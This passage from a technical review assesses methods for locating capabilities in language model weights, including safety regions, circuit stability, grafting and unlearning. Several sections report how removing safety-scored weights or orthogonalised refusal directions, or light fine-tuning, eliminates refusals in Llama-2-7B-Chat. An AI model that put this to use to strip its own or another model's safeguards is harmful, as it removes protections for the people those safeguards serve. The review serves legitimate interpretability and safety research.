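For each method that selects weights or neurons, Li, Su and colleagues used ten datasets of equal size, one from the original work on that method and nine from a large public collection of harmful questions. Each dataset covered many kinds of harm. They also ran every method on harmless instructions to find a "utility region", which they subtracted from each safety region.

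They measure overlap as the number of units in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one. The table gives the range across the models and cut-offs they tried.

| Method | Unit | Examples per dataset | Overlap | Overlap after subtracting the utility region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weight | 128 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weight | 128 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Row or column | 200 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
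| NLSR | LoRA weight | 2,000 | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Chance can't explain these overlaps, since ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have an overlap of about $10^{-19}$. Li, Su and colleagues still describe most of the overlaps they found as low to moderate, because the overlap would be 1 if the region did not depend on the dataset.

This measure is strict because a unit drops out of the intersection if even one search misses it, so the score can be low even when any two searches agree considerably. For example, if ten lists of 100 weights have 80 weights in common and the other 20 on each list appear on no other list, any two lists share 80 of 120 weights, an overlap of 0.67. But the ten lists together contain 280 different weights, so the ten-way overlap is 80/280, or 0.29. SNIP also scores 0.29 on Llama-2-7B-Chat at a cut-off of 1%.

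High overlap can also be misleading. On the same model and at the same cut-off, Wanda reaches an overlap of 0.57, about twice that of SNIP. Wanda ranks weights partly by their size, which is the same for every dataset. A method that ranked weights by size alone would reach a perfect overlap of 1, even though its ranking would contain no information about safety. Searches must agree for a location to be reliable, but their agreement can't show that they found the right capability.

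### What remains after subtraction

Subtracting the utility region lowered the overlap for every method. With SNIP on Llama-2-7B-Chat, it fell from 0.29 to 0.18 when the safety region was the top 1% of weights and the utility region the top 2%. With SafeNeuron on the same model, it fell from 0.62 to 0.16.

The same fall can occur in the ten imaginary lists. If the utility region contains 36 of the 80 common weights and none of the others, subtracting it leaves each list with 44 common weights and 20 of its own. The ten-way overlap is then 44/244, or 0.18. The searches are the same, but subtraction has removed the common weights that also matter for harmless requests, so a larger share of the remaining weights depends on the dataset.

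This is a serious problem for any method that labels parameters by set difference, as Xu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues do. The subtraction is meant to isolate the parameters specific to a capability, but it can also increase the proportion of noise among those that remain. A region may look stable before subtraction because it includes parameters that the model needs for almost everything, and the subtraction removes these.

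The choice of data strongly affects how much overlap remains. Li, Su and colleagues applied SafeNeuron to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding datasets one at a time and recalculating the overlap. When the last addition was another sample from the large public collection, the overlap fell by only 3.3%, which looked like convergence. When they instead added the original SafeNeuron dataset last, it fell by 23.7%. Repeating a search on samples from one source can therefore make the result look more stable than it is.

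They also built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, regions overlapped more when the requests were closer in meaning, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. These correlations come from only ten pairs of five kinds of harm, and the pairs aren't independent because each kind appears in four of them. For SafeNeuron, which they tested on twelve kinds, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

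SafeLayer produced no overlap figure. Its first stage compares internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests. Li, Su and colleagues found that these vectors began to diverge in the middle layers with all ten harmful datasets. The second stage sets the exact boundaries by scaling the weights of candidate layers and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Li, Su and colleagues could not reproduce the published refusal counts, and different question sets gave different boundaries. For Llama 2, the possible upper boundaries included layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, so the search did not settle on one location even with a whole layer as the unit.

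The located regions may still affect safety despite these results. Li, Su and colleagues present their results as a test of consistency, and suggest that safety may depend on different parameters for different inputs, or that other neurons may compensate when part of a region is frozen. If several groups of neurons can produce the same refusal, two searches may find different groups that overlap very little.

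### Do located components stay in place during training?

Freezing or training a located region also assumes that the location remains valid as the model changes. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by repeating a search throughout fine-tuning, mainly on Mistral-7B.

They looked for circuits, which are sets of components and the connections between them that produce a behaviour. A component is a single matrix, such as the query matrix of one attention head or one of a layer's feed-forward matrices. To measure the effect $I$ of a connection, they replaced the signal along it with the signal from another input and recorded the change in the model's output. Their measure of movement, circuit distance, adds up the changes in these effects between the original weights $\theta$ and the updated weights $\theta'$:

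$$\mathrm{CD}=\sum_{i\to j}\left|I_{\theta}(i\to j)-I_{\theta'}(i\to j)\right| ,$$

with an adjustment to make different tasks comparable.

If three connections have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before training and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 afterwards, the unadjusted distance is 0.8, and a different connection is now the most important. If all three original effects double instead, the distance is 1.0, although their order doesn't change. Circuit distance therefore increases when effects grow stronger, as well as when they shift to different connections.

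A second measure, circuit stability, is closer to a repeated search. Chen and colleagues draw two random subsets of a task's data, each with 20% of the examples, and find a circuit for each. They then calculate how well the two rankings of the connections agree, where a score of 1 means the order is the same.

The table shows results for two tasks that depend mainly on attention and two that test factual knowledge. In the induction task, the model completes a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The distances are in units of $10^{-5}$.

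| Task | Attention distance | Feed-forward distance | Attention stability | Feed-forward stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| FEVER (facts) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| zsRE (facts) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

In all four tasks, the distance is two to three times as large for attention as for the feed-forward part. Chen and colleagues conclude that skills based on attention move during training, while knowledge in the feed-forward layers mostly stays where it was. But the formula is a sum, and there are far more attention components because each head counts separately, so part of the gap could come from their number. The pattern also reversed in their test of choosing gendered pronouns, where the distance was 0.89 for attention and 0.95 for the feed-forward part.

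The distance also lacks a baseline. It is zero by definition before training, but two searches on the unchanged model with different examples would not find exactly the same circuit. Attention had lower stability as well as greater distance, as we would expect if some of the apparent movement were noise in the search. Another experiment in the paper suggests that noise does not explain all of it. When the fine-tuning data increased from 500 to 100,000 examples, attention stability rose from 0.55 to 0.70, but attention distance fell only from 1.57 to 1.50. The distance should have fallen much further if noise had caused most of it.

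Circuits changed even for tasks the model could already do. On examples that Mistral-7B answered perfectly before training, attention distances were between 0.80 and 1.06, compared with 1.35 to 1.89 for tasks where it started below 40% accuracy. Some of the change in the first group may have been damage, since training lowered accuracy there by three to seven points.

### Training the components of an old circuit

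Chen and colleagues then trained only the 800 components in the original circuit and froze the rest. For comparison, they trained 800 random components with the same balance between attention and feed-forward matrices. On an arithmetic task, training either set worked better than training the whole model, but the located components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. When the number of trained components varied from 500 to 4,000, accuracy ranged from 71% to 76% with located components and from 72% to 75% with random ones. Chen and colleagues argue that the located set does better at around 3,000 to 3,500 components, but by then it includes nearly 80% of all components, and the accuracy ranges suggest that any advantage is small.

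The paper is inconsistent about how much arithmetic accuracy improved. In one place accuracy never exceeds its starting level, and in another it rises by 33 points. The comparison between located and random components doesn't depend on the starting level, but the inconsistency is a reason to treat small differences with caution.

Many studies of unlearning, which removes knowledge or skills from a model, report that it works much better on located parameters than on random ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the choice of tasks, since most of those studies remove factual knowledge. They tested removing either hazardous biological knowledge or the induction skill. In the table, "forgetting" is the error rate on the removed material, and "retention" is accuracy on a separate question-answering task.

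| Trained components | Biology: forgetting | Biology: retention | Induction: forgetting | Induction: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Located | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

The located components beat the random ones by about two points on both biology measures and by less than one point on both induction measures. This fits the explanation, but there is only one task of each kind and the gaps are small.

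In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues trained the whole model on arithmetic, located the circuit afterwards, and then used that later circuit to decide which components of the original model to train. They report clearly higher accuracy on both arithmetic and the general task than with the original circuit. This procedure is impractical because it requires training the whole model first. But the result suggests that the original search failed because it found the circuit as it was before training, and that choosing the right components can still help.

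They also suggest that gradients may predict later circuits better than other signals, because training follows the gradient. On arithmetic, a gradient-based approximation of circuit search led to a distance of 1.27, compared with 1.55 for a search that learned which connections to keep. However, accuracies after training were 73% and 74% respectively, so the smaller distance did not improve performance.

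### Similar tasks and different tasks

Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, studied six classification tasks, such as judging sentiment, and six text generation tasks, such as writing summaries. They scored each feed-forward neuron by the absolute value of its activation times its gradient and took the top 10% for each task. They call these neurons "task-specific" even if they also score highly for other tasks, so a neuron could count as specific to all twelve.

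The selected neurons do matter for their tasks. After ordinary training on several tasks, Llama-2-7B averaged 87.7% on classification. Switching off the selected neurons lowered this to 76.0%, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 84.8%. Training only the selected neurons raised an untrained model from 53.3% to 83.2%, while training random neurons raised it only to 54.8%. These results support using the scores to measure importance, but they do not show that each task has its own neurons.

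Leng and Xiong then increased the share of neurons they trained. The lists of neurons for the training and test tasks overlapped more, and performance on the test tasks mostly improved. They suggest that shared neurons help a model apply what it learned on one task to another. But overlap has to grow as the lists get longer, and reaches 100% when both include every neuron, so the improvement could instead come from training more weights. They report that a further experiment, which controlled for the number of trained parameters, supports their conclusion. However, training on classification did not improve generation at all, even as the overlap increased, so sharing neurons is not enough for one task to help another.

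The similarity of the tasks shows up more clearly in the weights. Leng and Xiong trained six models on one task each. Within each model, they compared the weights of the neurons selected for the training task with the weights of those selected for a test task. The more similar the weights were, the better the model did on the test task, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.97. Each correlation has only six data points, three from models trained on classification and three from models trained on generation. Two clusters, one for each type of task, could produce correlations this high even if similarity didn't predict performance within either type. The similarity was highest in the middle layers for classification tasks and low near the input and output.

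Their results also show that sharing neurons between tasks can reduce accuracy. When they trained three tasks together, accuracy peaked with 70% of the selected neurons for classification and 50% for generation, then declined. When they trained each task separately, using more of the selected neurons always improved accuracy. They conclude that the tasks interfered with each other in their shared neurons.

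### Why overlap counts disagree

The size of the parameter unit can change the measured overlap. Suppose a model has 100 matrices, and two behaviours each depend on ten weights in every matrix but have no weight in common. The overlap is zero if we count weights and 100% if we count matrices. Large units can also hide sharing. A weight that is vital to both behaviours may hardly affect the average score of a matrix with millions of others, so the matrix may be labelled with only one behaviour.

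The cut-off also has a considerable effect on overlap. When Li, Su and colleagues raised the SNIP cut-off from 1% to 9% of the weights, the overlap between safety regions in Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 0.29 to 0.42. The choice between SNIP and Wanda as the scoring method made a larger difference.

Using the same prompt format for both behaviours raises the overlap count, while using different formats can make the behaviours look more separate than they are. A comparison of adherence and robustness therefore needs several prompt formats, each used for both behaviours.

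Overlap also depends on which capabilities are compared. Summarising an article and judging sentiment require quite different outputs, while adherence and noise robustness both require judging relevance. High overlap between the latter two would be unsurprising even if the model used separate parameters for the final decision about whether to use the document. Those parameters could be a small part of either list, and a count that weights every unit equally could easily miss them.

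## Removing or transplanting the located weights

Researchers can remove the located weights from a model that has a capability, or copy them into a related model that lacks it, and then measure what the model can do. This is an alternative to counting shared weights.

### Necessary weights and sufficient weights

Removing the located weights tests whether they are necessary for a capability, while transplanting them into another model tests whether they are enough to produce it, given the rest of that model.

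Removal and transplant tests can give conflicting results. If either of two neurons is enough for a behaviour, removing one leaves the behaviour intact, but copying it into a model that lacks both produces the behaviour. If the behaviour needs both neurons, removing either one destroys it, but copying only one into a model that lacks both does not produce it.

Weights can pass both tests and still serve more than one capability. For example, deleting the matrix that turns tokens into vectors would end a model's adherence, along with everything else it can do. A test of selectivity therefore has to measure other capabilities too, preferably after removing each capability's weights in turn. If removing the adherence weights lowers adherence from 70% to 30% and leaves noise robustness at 45%, adherence may just be more fragile, so that any damage of that size would affect it first. But if removing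 the robustness weights lowers robustness and leaves adherence unchanged, fragility can't explain both results.

### Grafting fine-tuned weights onto the original model

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, ran a transplant test on RoBERTa-base, a small language model. They fine-tuned it on 13 classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or deciding whether one sentence implies another. They then copied a few of the fine-tuned weights back into the original model:

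$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \gamma \otimes (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}) .$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the weights before and after fine-tuning, and $\gamma$ has a 1 for every weight set to its fine-tuned value and a 0 for the rest. Panigrahi and colleagues chose $\gamma$ by starting from the weights that had changed most, then adjusting the selection by gradient descent on the task's loss.

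Fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the total, were enough to keep at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task when the training sets were large. On the sentiment task SST-2, the grafted model scored 92.4% and the fine-tuned model 92.3%. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the scores were 84.7% and 88.0%. Equally small sets of random weights, or of the weights that had changed most, did much worse.

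The 95% figure slightly overstates the graft's effect, because guessing on a task with two possible answers already scores about 50%. If the original model starts at that level on QNLI, the graft recovers 34.7 of the 38 points gained by fine-tuning, or 91%, which is still a large share for so few weights.

The grafted weights are sufficient only in combination with the original model. When Panigrahi and colleagues set all the unselected weights to zero instead of their original values, the model failed at the tasks even if it kept 90% of its weights. The few thousand grafted weights therefore can't contain a whole skill such as judging sentiment. They more likely redirect abilities that the model had before fine-tuning.

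Selecting the weights is also a form of training, because 8,500 changes are chosen from roughly 85 million to minimise a task's loss. The chosen combination could work well even if the fine-tuned model also relies on many other changes. Resetting the selected weights to their original values in the fine-tuned model would test whether its performance depends on those changes.

The values of the weights matter as well as their location. The same few thousand weights learned somewhat different skills when Panigrahi and colleagues trained only those weights, starting again from the original model. The retrained model was more accurate than the graft on QNLI (87.4% against 84.7%) but less accurate on MNLI (67.0% against 71.8%), a related task with no training data in this test.

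How a model is trained can affect whether a skill is concentrated in few enough weights for a small graft to work. The results above come from plain gradient descent. With AdamW, a more common training method, small grafts from models trained on a single task performed poorly unless Panigrahi and colleagues added a penalty on the total change in the weights.

The best evidence for separability comes from a model trained on eight tasks at once. The sets of weights located for each task had little overlap, and grafting one set mainly improved its own task and a few similar ones. The benefit didn't always go both ways. MRPC and QQP both involve recognising paraphrases, but the MRPC weights helped with QQP while the QQP weights didn't help with MRPC. Grafting the sets for several tasks together kept around 70% of those tasks' improvement from training, without a comparable gain on unrelated tasks.

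Separate sets can also reduce forgetting. After ordinary training on QNLI and then two other tasks, accuracy on QNLI fell from 88.0% to 67.5%. With a separate set of weights for each task, it was 86.5%. However, the method restores the unselected weights to their original values and selects grafts by task, so it requires a task label, which a model that answers from documents doesn't receive.

### Removing weights that support refusals

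To test removal, Wei and colleagues scored each weight of Llama-2-7B-Chat on refusals of harmful requests and on ordinary instructions. They call individual weights "neurons".

Removing the weights with the highest safety scores ended the refusals, but average accuracy on six general tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375 on average, because three of the tests have two answer options and the others usually have four. The model had apparently lost everything the tests measure. If only refusals had been measured, this would have looked like a success in locating the safety weights.

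Set difference was more selective. When Wei and colleagues excluded weights that also scored highly on ordinary instructions, removing less than 3% of the model's weights almost eliminated refusals, while average accuracy stayed above 0.5. They describe the effect on general ability as mild, but at 0.5 the model keeps only about 61% of its original lead in accuracy over random guessing. These figures come from the best trade-offs they found after trying many combinations of cut-offs for the two lists.

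Wei and colleagues' measure of safety makes the damage harder to interpret, because it counts any response without one of the usual refusal phrases as unsafe, including nonsense. They note that removing weights needed for grammatical text can weaken refusals for that reason. The narrow definition of noise robustness has the opposite problem, since a model that produces nonsense takes no answer from an irrelevant document and would count as perfectly robust.

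Removing directions was more selective than removing weights. In each matrix, Wei and colleagues found the output directions that mattered most for refusals. Removing only the top one lowered accuracy to 0.38. When they removed only the parts of the leading safety directions orthogonal to the directions important for ordinary instructions, accuracy stayed at 0.58 and the model failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests. Refusing requests and following ordinary instructions therefore shared many important weights but were easier to separate as directions, as in the two-weight model in the introduction.

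How accurately part of a model predicts a behaviour is a poor guide to the effect of removing that part. For over half of the attention heads, a simple classifier using only that head's activations could distinguish harmful from harmless requests with more than 95% accuracy. But removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers did more general damage than removing the weights found by set difference, for the same loss of refusals.

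The highest-scoring safety and utility weights generally overlapped less in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices. This fits the idea that feed-forward matrices contain more specialised weights. However, searches with other data find partly different safety weights, so the exact boundary between safety and utility weights is uncertain.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether freezing the safety weights would protect refusals during further training. With no weights frozen, the model failed to refuse 91% of harmful requests after training on 50 harmless instructions. Freezing the 48% of weights with the highest safety scores left that figure unchanged, and freezing the top 67% lowered it only to 85%. The original refusals may depend on the frozen weights, but training can apparently weaken refusals by changing other weights.

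### Suppressing one capability with a small trained change

Deleting a weight removes its contribution to every behaviour. *SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) instead trains a LoRA adapter to remove one capability from Llama-3.2-1B. The adapter has rank 2, so it can change each matrix in only two directions, but these directions can involve every weight. One part of the loss trains the model to be equally likely to choose a correct answer and a wrong one. A second part keeps the adapter's output small on ordinary text, to protect other abilities.

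Fu and colleagues compared this with eight methods that locate important components and then add noise to the ten highest-ranked ones. The table shows one of these methods, attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much replacing a component's activation would change the answer. The general score is the average accuracy on 24 tasks, which was 0.50 before any intervention.

| Capability | SCALPEL: target drop | SCALPEL: general score | Attribution patching: target drop | Attribution patching: general score |
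|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Common sense | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Indirect objects | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Analogies | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

SCALPEL lowered accuracy more than any of the eight alternatives on every task, and did much less damage elsewhere. The "indirect objects" task involves working out from a sentence who received something. Another method, causal tracing, lowered accuracy on this task by 0.38 but also reduced the general score to 0.04.

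The comparison favours SCALPEL because only its adapter is trained to preserve other abilities. Adding noise to a component disrupts everything that component does, even if the method has located the capability correctly. The results show that a small trained change can suppress a capability quite selectively, but they don't establish which method locates it best.

The general score may also hide damage to related abilities. If a model lost 24 percentage points on one of the 24 tasks and nothing on the others, its average would fall by only one point. Removing common sense lowered the average by three points, which could reflect a slight loss on every task or a large loss on a few related ones, such as causal and spatial reasoning. Removing either adherence or noise robustness is most likely to damage the other, so an average over unrelated tasks would be a particularly weak check for these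 two.

The measured drops are uncertain too. Each capability has 200 to 400 examples, and only a tenth of them are for testing, so a drop of 0.20 is four to eight questions. Fu and colleagues report a drop for common sense of 0.21 in one comparison and 0.36 in another, for the same model family.

They interpret their results as evidence that capabilities occupy only a few directions in weight space, partly because adapters of higher rank often removed less of a capability. With ranks of 1, 2, 4 and 8, accuracy on common sense fell by 0.03, 0.21, 0.03 and 0.03. But an adapter of rank 8 can make any change that an adapter of rank 2 can make, so its weaker result must come from how training went and is weak evidence of how many directions the capability occupies.

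There is also a difference between suppressing a capability and removing it. For answers of one token, the printed loss is

$$\log p(y^+) - \log p(y^-) .$$

This measure is zero when the model assigns both answers equal probability, and it falls below zero as the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one. A model that reliably chose the wrong answer would still need to distinguish it from the right one, so much of the original capability would remain in the network even though accuracy would be zero.

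### Copying active channels between related models

*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used activations to decide which weights to transplant. Its method, ACT, requires two models with a common origin, one of which is better at the target ability. ACT runs the same text through both models and measures how much each channel's activation differs between them. A channel is usually one output of a matrix, so its weights are one row of that matrix.

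The main experiment paired Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, with a version specialised in mathematics. Large differences were concentrated in a few channels, typically under 5%. Jin and colleagues selected the top 1% of channels for each combination of subject and language and concluded that different abilities have largely separate channels.

The overlap figures support this conclusion much more strongly for languages than for subjects. The lists for mathematics and science shared 68% of their channels in English and 81% in Arabic, while the lists for English and Arabic shared only about 25% in mathematics and 26% in science. Two lists of this size would share 1% by chance. The method therefore found channels whose activity depended mostly on the language of the text.

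They then tried to restore the mathematics model's performance on science questions in nine languages by moving some of its weights towards the general model's values. They combined the channels selected for the nine languages, which covered 4.73% of the model's weights, and moved these weights 40% of the way. Average science accuracy rose from 12.3% to 16.0%, while accuracy on mathematics in English and Chinese fell from 88.2% to 87.4%. Three methods that merge the models without using activations reached 13.0% to 13.4% on science, with similar accuracy in mathematics.

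The transplant closed 28% of the gap to the general model, which scored 25.5%. The science questions come from GPQA, a test with four answer options, so guessing would score about 25%. The general model scored barely above chance, and the mathematics model scored well below chance, perhaps because it often failed to give a usable answer. The copied weights may have helped the model answer in the right language or format without transferring any scientific knowledge.

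Jin and colleagues also combined three versions of LLaMA-2-13B that specialised in mathematics, science and code. Locating the weights made almost no difference here, as ACT averaged 41.8% across the three subjects and merging the models without selecting channels averaged 41.6%. Jin and colleagues suggest that these models had changed less during their specialised training, so even unselective merging caused little interference.

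Jin and colleagues also compared choosing channels by the difference in activation with choosing them by the change in the weights. The top 1% by each measure shared only 3.8% to 5.6% of their channels. The researchers take this to mean that activations can be used to find weights that are important for an ability but that fine-tuning hasn't trained well.

A simpler explanation is that earlier layers can change a channel's activation by changing its inputs. Suppose a channel has weights of 1 and 2 in both models. Its activation is 3 with inputs of 1 and 1, and 6 with inputs of 2 and 2. If one model supplied the first pair of inputs and the other supplied the second, the channel would rank highly. But copying its weights from one model to the other would have no effect, because they are already identical.

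### Weights that create a signal and parts that pass it on

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two cases. They studied models, mainly Llama-3.2-3B, before and after training to follow instructions. The tasks had rules a program can check, such as writing without commas or entirely in capital letters.

They first found a direction in the trained model's internal vectors that distinguishes prompts with the instruction from the same prompts without it. Let $F(M)$ measure how closely the vectors of a model $M$ align with that direction. If $M_c$ is the base model after it receives the trained weights of one component $c$, the component's score is the average over prompts of

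$$E(c) = \frac{F(M_c)-F(M_{\text{base}})}{F(M_{\text{trained}})-F(M_{\text{base}})} .$$

If the alignment is 0.2 in the base model and 0.7 in the trained model, a neuron that raises it from 0.2 to 0.25 by itself scores 0.1, because it restores a tenth of the difference. For comparison, Sun and colleagues also tried copying each component's activation instead of its weights.

The two methods selected different parts of the network. On the task of writing in capital letters, copying activations mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights mostly identified neurons in earlier layers. Removing a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but transplanting their weights into the base model restored little of it, so the heads were necessary but far from sufficient. Sun and colleagues got clearer results with the early neurons. Removing them reduced performance,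 and transplanting them restored much more of it than transplanting the heads did.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the neurons help create the signal to follow the instruction and the heads pass it on to later layers. To support this, they traced which neurons supply the 20 most important heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the overlap between these neurons and those found by copying weights averaged 35% and reached 54% for the best-matching head, so the two searches seem to have found connected parts of one process. A method that selects units by their activations could easily label the heads as the location of a capability, even though most of the relevant weight changes are elsewhere.

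The early neurons did not act independently. Removing one had little effect, but removing a fairly small group caused performance to collapse suddenly.

The most important heads and neurons for six types of instruction had limited overlap. When Sun and colleagues transplanted the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction, performance usually improved most on that instruction, with smaller gains on some others. The transplants are better evidence of separability than the overlap alone, because they measure how each set affects several tasks. The smaller gains also fit the finding from grafting that similar tasks can benefit from each other's weights.

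The experiments also show how well gradients predict the effect of a transplant. For each weight, Sun and colleagues multiplied its change during training by the gradient of the alignment, then summed the products over each component. They compared the resulting ranking with the one from actual transplants. The two lists of the top 1,000 neurons shared 80% of their members in Llama-3.2-3B, 53% in Llama-3.1-8B and 49% in Llama-2-13B. The estimate is still useful because testing every neuron in the largest model took about 20 days of computation, while the gradients took 28 seconds. But around half of the neurons it selects might not be on the list from actual transplants.

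### A few weights that the whole model needs

The early neurons mattered most for their own instruction, but a high score can also mark a weight that the model needs for almost everything. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, ranked weights by

$$-w_j g_j ,$$

which is weight times gradient with its sign reversed. In LLaMA3.2-3B, setting about 1,500 of the selected weights to zero reduced performance to nearly zero on most of their tests, which covered coding, mathematics and common sense. This was about one weight in two million.

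Removing the same number of weights with the largest values or gradients did not cause the same collapse. In one example, Datta and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to divide $20 between Greg and his three younger siblings. After they removed 8,000 weights selected by their score, the model repeated the name "Greg" endlessly. When they removed the same number selected by size or gradient alone, it still solved the problem.

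If researchers had chosen these weights with mathematics problems and tested the model only on mathematics, they could have concluded that these were the weights for arithmetic. Endless repetition suggests a more general failure to produce text. Most of the selected weights were in the last layers regardless of which task was used to score them, which also suggests that many of them contribute to the output as a whole. Some failures were more specific, as when the model wrote fluently but divided the money among three people instead of four. Testing the model on coding and ordinary conversation after removing the weights chosen on mathematics would help distinguish a loss of arithmetic from a general collapse.

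Datta and colleagues found that removing the weights with the most negative scores made the model collapse, as did removing those with the most positive scores. To first order, the score equals the change in loss from removing a weight, so removing the weights with the most negative scores should have improved the model. Deletion is evidently too large a change for the first-order prediction to be accurate, as in the two-weight model.

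Weights that every response depends on will score highly on refusals, mathematics and retrieved documents alike, which may explain why removing the top safety weights in the study by Wei and colleagues left the model no better than guessing. Set difference can exclude these weights only if they also score highly on the comparison data. A search for adherence that subtracts only the weights important for noise robustness could still keep weights that the model needs for coding or writing grammatical sentences.

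## Checks against random weights and planted locations

Training a set of located weights often improves the behaviour used to find them. This improvement alone is weak evidence that the search found the right weights, because training other weights can often achieve the same result. Researchers can check this by repeating the training on the same number of randomly chosen weights of the same type. They can also build a model that stores something in a location they chose in advance, then test whether a search finds it.

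The random controls described so far gave mixed results. Random neurons were almost useless in Leng and Xiong's classification tasks, about as good as the located components in Chen and colleagues' arithmetic task, and somewhere in between in the control for NeuRIT. Xu and colleagues report no such control for their matrices. The more systematic checks come from research on editing facts in a model or making it unlearn them.

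### What a successful edit leaves open

Many early studies confirmed a location by changing the neurons or weights there and checking that the model's behaviour changed as expected. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, accepted this as a reasonable step but argued that it doesn't show whether edits work better where the localisation signal is stronger, whether that component had to be edited, or whether it was the best one to edit. They studied causal tracing, which corrupts the input and then ranks parts of a network by how much restoring their activations brings back the correct answer. They concluded that these rankings did not predict where an edit would succeed.

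The two-weight model shows how an edit in the wrong place can succeed. Suppose its weights start at 1 and 0.5, and learning a new fact changes only the first, to 2. For the inputs (1, 3), the output rises from 2.5 to 3.5. Resetting the first weight to 1 reverses this, but so does lowering the second, unchanged weight from 0.5 to about 0.17. A test on these inputs can't distinguish the two repairs. For the inputs (1, 0), which could represent a rephrased question about the fact, the first repair restores the original output of 1, while the second leaves it at 2.

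### Random neurons against located ones

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) ran the random control on three published search methods. The experiments used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and tried to make two models forget 10% of it and retain the rest. They treated each neuron's row of $W_2$ as one parameter unit.

- "Activations" ranks neurons by the size of their activation times the length of their row.
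- MemFlex picks rows with a large gradient on the facts to forget, provided that the gradient on the retained facts points in a sufficiently different direction.
- WAGLE starts from weight times gradient on the facts to forget, and adjusts it for interference with the retained facts.

For each method, they trained only the top 10% of rows, using negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability of the unwanted answers relative to the original model. They then repeated this with a random 10% of the rows.

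A method can appear to forget more because it damages the whole model more, so Lee, Hwang and colleagues compared the trade-off between forgetting and retention. They measured extraction strength, the fraction of an answer the model can produce by itself. If the model needs the first three of ten tokens before it completes the rest correctly, its extraction strength is 0.7. They mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions, measured forgetting and retention for each mixture, and calculated the area under the resulting curve. Their other measure is TOFU's forgetting score at the point where the model's general usefulness has fallen to 95% of its starting value. Higher is better for both measures, which for the forgetting score means closer to zero.

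| Selected rows | Llama-3.1-8B: area | Llama-3.1-8B: forgetting | OLMo-2-7B: area | OLMo-2-7B: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random rows did best in every column. Their lead over WAGLE in the first column is less than one standard deviation between random draws (0.005), but most of the other gaps are several standard deviations. The located rows may have done worse because they include some that the model needs for almost any text.

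When Lee, Hwang and colleagues trained only 5% of the rows or used another unlearning objective, WAGLE led slightly in area, by 0.005, but still did worse on the forgetting score. Random selection did better on both measures when they used WAGLE's original procedure, which selects individual weights. However, that procedure trains 80% of the weights, and two random selections of that size overlap by two-thirds.

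*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on data derived from TOFU. The paper compared its own selection method with ten others, including random selection. Random selection ranked third among those ten under both objectives tested, ahead of seven methods, including WAGLE and MemFlex.

### Editing the layers where a model looks up a fact

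Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reply that the value of localisation depends on what one searches for. They distinguish two stages in recalling a fact. When a model processes an athlete's name, some of its feed-forward layers add information about the person's sport to the name's vector. Later components extract this information and turn it into an answer. Methods such as causal tracing measure effects on the output, so Guo and colleagues expected them to favour the extraction stage. Changing that stage could block one route to the answer while leaving the information in the model.

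To find the lookup stage, they used a set of 1,567 athletes who each played one of three sports. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the correct sport from the model's internal vectors after each layer, and selected the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. This doesn't work for CounterFact, a collection of more varied facts whose answers don't fall into a few categories. For those facts, they first found the components that act directly on the output, and then the feed-forward layers that contribute most to the answer through those components.

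They then trained the selected components of three models so that the models gave a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes but kept the other facts. They allowed the same number of weights to change under each selection method. On multiple-choice questions, a format not used in the edit, models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer more often than models with other localised edits, by a margin of more than 40%.

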